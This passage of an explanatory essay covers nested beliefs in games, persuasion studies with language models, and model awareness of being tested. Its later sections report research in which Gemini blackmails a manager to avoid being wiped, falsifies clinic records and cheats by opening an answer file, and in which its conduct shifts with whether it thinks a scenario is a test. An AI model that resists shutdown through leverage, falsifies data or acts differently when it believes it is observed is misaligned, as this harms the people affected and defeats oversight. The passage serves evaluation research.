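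## Games, persuasion and tests the model recognises

Unlike a character in a test story, an opponent in a game knows about you and is trying to guess what you will do. To respond well, you may need a belief about what they believe about you. Nested beliefs should therefore be especially useful in games, but they are also harder to detect there, because researchers see only moves and messages, and many lines of thought can lead to the same move.

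### What an extra layer is worth

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) wrote programs that each reason about an opponent at a fixed order of theory of mind, then had them play each other at games including rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Amy and Ben have both been playing mostly rock.

| Amy's order | What Amy thinks | Her move |
|---|---|---|
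| 0 | Ben will play rock again | paper |
| 1 | Ben expects rock from her, so he will play paper | scissors |
| 2 | Ben thinks she expects rock from him and will play paper, so he will play scissors | rock |
| 3 | Ben thinks she thinks he expects rock from her, so he will prepare for scissors by playing rock | paper |

When there are only three moves, third-order reasoning brings Amy back to the move she would have made without considering Ben's beliefs. De Weerd and colleagues therefore added a version with five moves, in which the cycle takes longer to repeat. In another five-move version, each move beats two others, so a player's choice reveals less about what she expected. The fourth game is a bidding contest over five rounds, in which each player has tokens worth one to five and can use each token only once.

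In all four games, first-order and second-order programs clearly beat opponents that used fewer layers, while a third layer added little. *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) reports similar diminishing returns above the second order when programs traded with each other.

If this also holds for people, competition gives them a good reason to use one nested belief and much less reason to go deeper. That fits the difficulty most adults have with long chains of nested beliefs. It also suggests that the human text used to train models contains many more useful examples of second-order reasoning than of fourth-order reasoning, though nobody has counted them.

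The simulations compare programs with more layers to programs with fewer, which leaves out other ways to win. In all four games, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average, so extra layers help only against an opponent with habits. A player can also exploit habits without thinking about beliefs. If Ben's next move in rock-paper-scissors depends only on the last round, Amy can predict it by keeping a table of what he does after each of the nine possible rounds. This works however many layers he uses to choose his moves.

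### Models in a money-request game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on a game designed to measure depth of reasoning. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they asked for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20, the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on.

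Gao and colleagues describe 17 as the typical choice among the 108 people in the original experiment. On the level-k account, 17 is the first choice that requires a nested belief. A player asks for 17 if she expects the other player to ask for 18. He would ask for 18 if he thought she would ask for 19 because she expected him to ask for 20.

Each model played 1,000 separate sessions between February and April 2024. The more advanced models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, mostly asked for 20 or 19, which requires no belief about anyone's beliefs. GPT-3.5 spread its requests across the whole range.

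These choices are poor evidence that the models could not reason more deeply. Claude 3 Opus explained some of its high requests as fairness to the other player, and it sometimes treated the bonus as going to whoever asked for one shekel more. GPT-4's explanation for choosing 19 was that it disliked losses. But its choices stayed the same when Gao and colleagues changed the payoffs so that any request below 20 carried the same fixed loss, which doesn't fit that explanation.

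The models' depth of reasoning also depended on details that should not matter. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English, although the rules were the same. GPT-3.5 changed its choices when the prompt told it to act as a rational player or as a human.

Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the better-known game of guessing two-thirds of the average. Gao and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised that game, so they asked each model 100 times to state the rules of both it and the money-request game. The models got the guessing game's rules right 75–100% of the time, but almost never those of the money-request game. This makes a good score in the guessing game weaker evidence of reasoning about other players, though it doesn't prove that the models are copying published results.

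All of these models are more than two years old, so their low requests are weak evidence of what current systems can do, and it is still hard to interpret the choices.

### Matching people's choices without levels

A player can do well in the money-request game just by knowing how often people make each request. The expected payoff for asking for *x* shekels, when *x* is below 20, is

*x* + 20 × P(the other player asks for *x* + 1).

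If records show that 30% of players ask for 17, asking for 16 brings 16 + 20 × 0.3 = 22 shekels on average, which is better than a certain 20. Level-k theory would describe a request for 16 as four steps of reasoning, but a player using these records can choose it after this one calculation.

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the choices and reasons that participants gave in the original experiment. A statistical test did not detect a difference between its requests and the human ones. Nobody had built levels into the network or told it to reason about other players step by step. This supports the earlier point that a predictor can reproduce the results of people's recursive reasoning without reasoning recursively itself. Some participants said they had just guessed, so some of the choices the network learned to reproduce may not have involved recursive reasoning.

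Gao and colleagues warn that this match does not show how the network would play in an unfamiliar situation. They also tried Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on a large set of human choices from psychology experiments. Centaur's requests varied, as people's do, but did not match the human pattern.

A change to the rules can distinguish a player who reasons about others from one who only knows their past choices. In one variant, asking for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. This makes 20 more attractive, so a player who considers how others will see the rules should expect more requests for 20 and ask for 19. People did ask for 19 more often. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices, and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12. Claude 3 Sonnet moved towards 19, as people did, but its overall depth of reasoning increased while theirs fell.

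### Deciding what to reveal

In a persuasion task, the player tries to change the other side's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test whether models can plan such changes. A persuader has to get a target to choose one of three proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three things.

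In one game, the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. The target dislikes fast development and likes public trust. If the persuader reveals that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. But if the persuader also reveals that B slows development and increases trust, the target picks B. Every game works like this, so a persuader who tells the target everything will lose.

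The target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the proposal that suited it best given what it knew. The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in the Revealed condition, but had to ask in the Hidden condition.

Someone who reveals facts at random will occasionally succeed. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two ruin the plan and five make no difference. After *n* random disclosures, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

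(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both necessary ones. Their product is highest, at 7.5%, with six disclosures.

The 124 human participants succeeded in 29% of Hidden games and 22% of Revealed games. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview succeeded in 78% of Revealed games, but did 11 percentage points worse than people in Hidden games, or about 18%. Other figures in the same paper imply between 10% and 20%. The model was therefore much better than people at working out which facts would change the target's mind, as long as it didn't have to find out what the target knew and wanted.

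The main mistake o1-preview made was asking too little. It asked about everything the target knew and wanted in less than a quarter of games, while people did so in about 40%. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people.

Moore and colleagues then changed the Hidden game. When the prompt included an example of a successful game, o1-preview's success rate rose to 60%. When the model had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing at each turn, the rate was 80%, about the same as when it could see the answers. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the gains are large. They suggest that o1-preview could use information about the target's mind but often failed to recognise that it needed to ask for that information.

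Moore and colleagues reply that knowing to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, because it shows that the persuader has a picture of the target with gaps to fill. That is reasonable, since someone who never wonders what others know would be bad at dealing with them. But it means the Hidden score measures several skills at once.

The game also doesn't require a nested belief. The persuader needs only first-order reasoning about what the target knows and wants, and what it will believe after hearing a fact. The target believes whatever it hears and never wonders why the persuader mentioned A and C but not B. A suspicious target would make the game recursive, because the persuader would have to consider what the target thinks the persuader is hiding.

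### Persuading people

People can be suspicious in this way, and a follow-up study used them as targets. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. In the first experiment, the target was again the program, and the human scores came from the earlier study. In the second, people played the target with values the researchers assigned. In the third, the targets were people who decided according to their own values.

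| Target | Condition | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

With human targets, o3 scored higher than human persuaders in every condition, but its lead was statistically significant only in the Revealed ones. An earlier version of the paper's abstract said, without this qualification, that models outperformed people across all conditions. The samples are also small (the 94% is 17 successes out of 18 games). Moore and colleagues excluded about 60% of the games with human targets, mostly because the target's choice before any persuasion didn't fit the values they had assigned or estimated.

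Against people with assigned values, o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions and revealed 4.4 facts per Hidden game. That approach had failed against the program, so Moore and colleagues checked what the program would have chosen after the same conversations. It would have picked the persuader's proposal in 2% of the Hidden games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. So o3 wasn't finding the right two facts without asking, and the human persuaders mostly weren't either.

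Human targets differed from the program in several ways that made them easier to persuade. They volunteered what they wanted. When two proposals looked equally good, they could go along with the persuader, whereas the program always kept its first choice. They were also open to arguments about what to value. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. Even so, the people with assigned values never made a choice that was worse for them than the program's would have been, and in 19% of games they made a better one.

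Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning changes to those people's mental states. The experiments support this because they separate success at persuasion from success at the planning task. Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive moves, while people can use a causal model of the mind. The evidence for this second claim is weaker. As they acknowledge, o3 might have failed the first Hidden condition because of limits in planning or memory, or because it was accustomed to partners who volunteer information.

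A 65% success rate when the target's beliefs and wishes are visible might come from a simple matching rule, such as looking for facts that fit what the target likes, or from a good first-order model of how beliefs and wishes lead to choices. Persuasion scores can't show which. They are even weaker evidence about nested beliefs, because nobody measured whether the persuaders considered what their targets thought of them.

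### "This is a test" and "they think I don't know"

When a model notices that it is being tested, some of the thoughts it may have involve nested beliefs. The most common one does not, though it might seem to be about what the tester believes.

| The model's thought | Order |
|---|---|
| This scenario is a test | 0 |
| The tester wants to see whether I will refuse | 1 |
| The tester thinks I don't know this is a test | 2 |

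The first thought is about the situation and needs no theory of mind, the second attributes a wish to somebody, and only the third is a nested belief.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied what Gemini 3.1 Pro does when it suspects that a scenario is artificial. The model often behaved badly even when its written reasoning clearly described the scenario as contrived. Researchers often assume that a model will behave better if it recognises a test. The team cites evidence that Claude does behave better, and that its behaviour gets worse when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested.

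The team used three sets of scenarios. In the first, the model has a task that conflicts with ethics, such as completing a clinic's patient records when some data is missing. In the second, it has 15 guesses to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and could cheat by opening the file that contains the answer. In the third, it learns that a manager called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably avoided unethical actions in all three sets.

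A second model read Gemini's reasoning and classified how Gemini seemed to interpret its situation. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when its reasoning treated the situation as a safety test or an attempt to trap it, and more often when its reasoning treated the situation as a puzzle or a simulation. In one run, Gemini called blackmailing Kyle the undeniable "solution" to the puzzle.

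These results suggest that Gemini's behaviour depends on what it thinks the scenario is for, though the team says it has no direct evidence that the belief causes the behaviour. Even if it does, a first-order belief about what the tester wants would be enough to explain the results. So would a learned association between certain kinds of prompt and certain responses, since tight deadlines and affairs revealed in emails are common in puzzles and thrillers.

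Some runs fit neither explanation neatly. In one, Gemini called the task a "classic AI ethics test", then "an incredibly clever puzzle", and falsified the data anyway. A model with a settled view of what the tester wanted would be unlikely to do that.

### Does training favour thinking about what users expect?

One argument for expecting nested beliefs in chatbots draws on social life, where people who compete or cooperate have to think about how others see them. For example, after her secret look into the tin, Carol has to act surprised at teatime if she wants Ben to go on thinking that she thinks the cake is in the box. Chatbots face a similar pressure because developers train them to give responses that people prefer, and it helps to know what users want and what they expect from the chatbot. Training should therefore favour chatbots that represent what users believe, including what users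 believe about the chatbot.

The next step in the argument is that a language model is fundamentally a predictor. Its own words become part of the text it has to continue, so to predict accurately it also has to predict itself. On this view, Gemini continues the blackmail scenario in whatever way seems most coherent, rather than pursuing a fixed goal. Because the story points so heavily towards blackmail, Gemini continues it with blackmail, even after writing that it is in a safety test.

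The first part of the argument makes it plausible that models form first-order beliefs about users, such as "The user expects me to answer in French", because these are useful in many conversations. Thoughts about what the user thinks the model knows are useful in fewer, for example when a user leaves something out because they assume the model has already read it. As with text prediction in general, training rewards the right response however the model arrives at it, so a rule that works for most users may be enough.

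The second part explains Gemini's confused runs better than a stable preference would, but it also makes nested beliefs less necessary. A model can continue a thriller about blackmail using the patterns of such stories, without representing what the tester believes. The explanation is also hard to test, because if Gemini had refused, we could equally say that refusal was the most coherent way to continue a story about a safety test. To be useful, the explanation would have to predict which continuation a model will produce.

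### Telling nested beliefs from learned cues

Written reasoning can help, but a model's account of its own thinking may be wrong or incomplete, as GPT-4's remark about disliking losses shows. Google DeepMind found many runs with only faint signs that Gemini suspected something, so awareness may affect behaviour without appearing clearly in the text. A model could also write "the tester thinks I don't know" because it was trained on many discussions of AI testing that contain such sentences.

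The team considers it unlikely that Gemini calls a scenario a puzzle to excuse its behaviour, since current models show little evidence of such long-range strategy and Gemini's reasoning shows no sign of it. The strategy would also take a nested belief, because Gemini would have to want researchers to believe that it believed it was solving a puzzle.

A better test would keep the signs of a test the same and change only what the tester believes about the model. Suppose a researcher called Dana asks a model to complete a clinic's records, and the model finds a memo saying the clinic is invented. The story has three versions.

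| How the model came to see the memo | Does Dana think the model knows it is a test? | What Dana should conclude if it refuses to falsify records |
|---|---|---|
| Dana openly gave it the memo | yes | little about how it treats real clinics |
| Dana left the memo there by accident | no | it would probably refuse at a real clinic too |
| Dana left it by accident, then saw in a log that the model had read it | yes | little about how it treats real clinics |

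The model recognises all three versions as tests, so that recognition alone can't distinguish them. A rule based on the word "accident" would give the wrong answer for the third version. Researchers could ask the model what Dana will conclude, then reword the stories and reverse the order of events to block other shortcuts.

Asking directly would tell the model whose beliefs to consider, an objection Wagner and colleagues raised against story tests. Researchers could instead watch what the model does without asking it about Dana. But a well-behaved model should refuse to falsify the records in all three versions, so researchers would need a harmless choice that depends on what Dana believes, such as whether the model tells her it has seen the memo.
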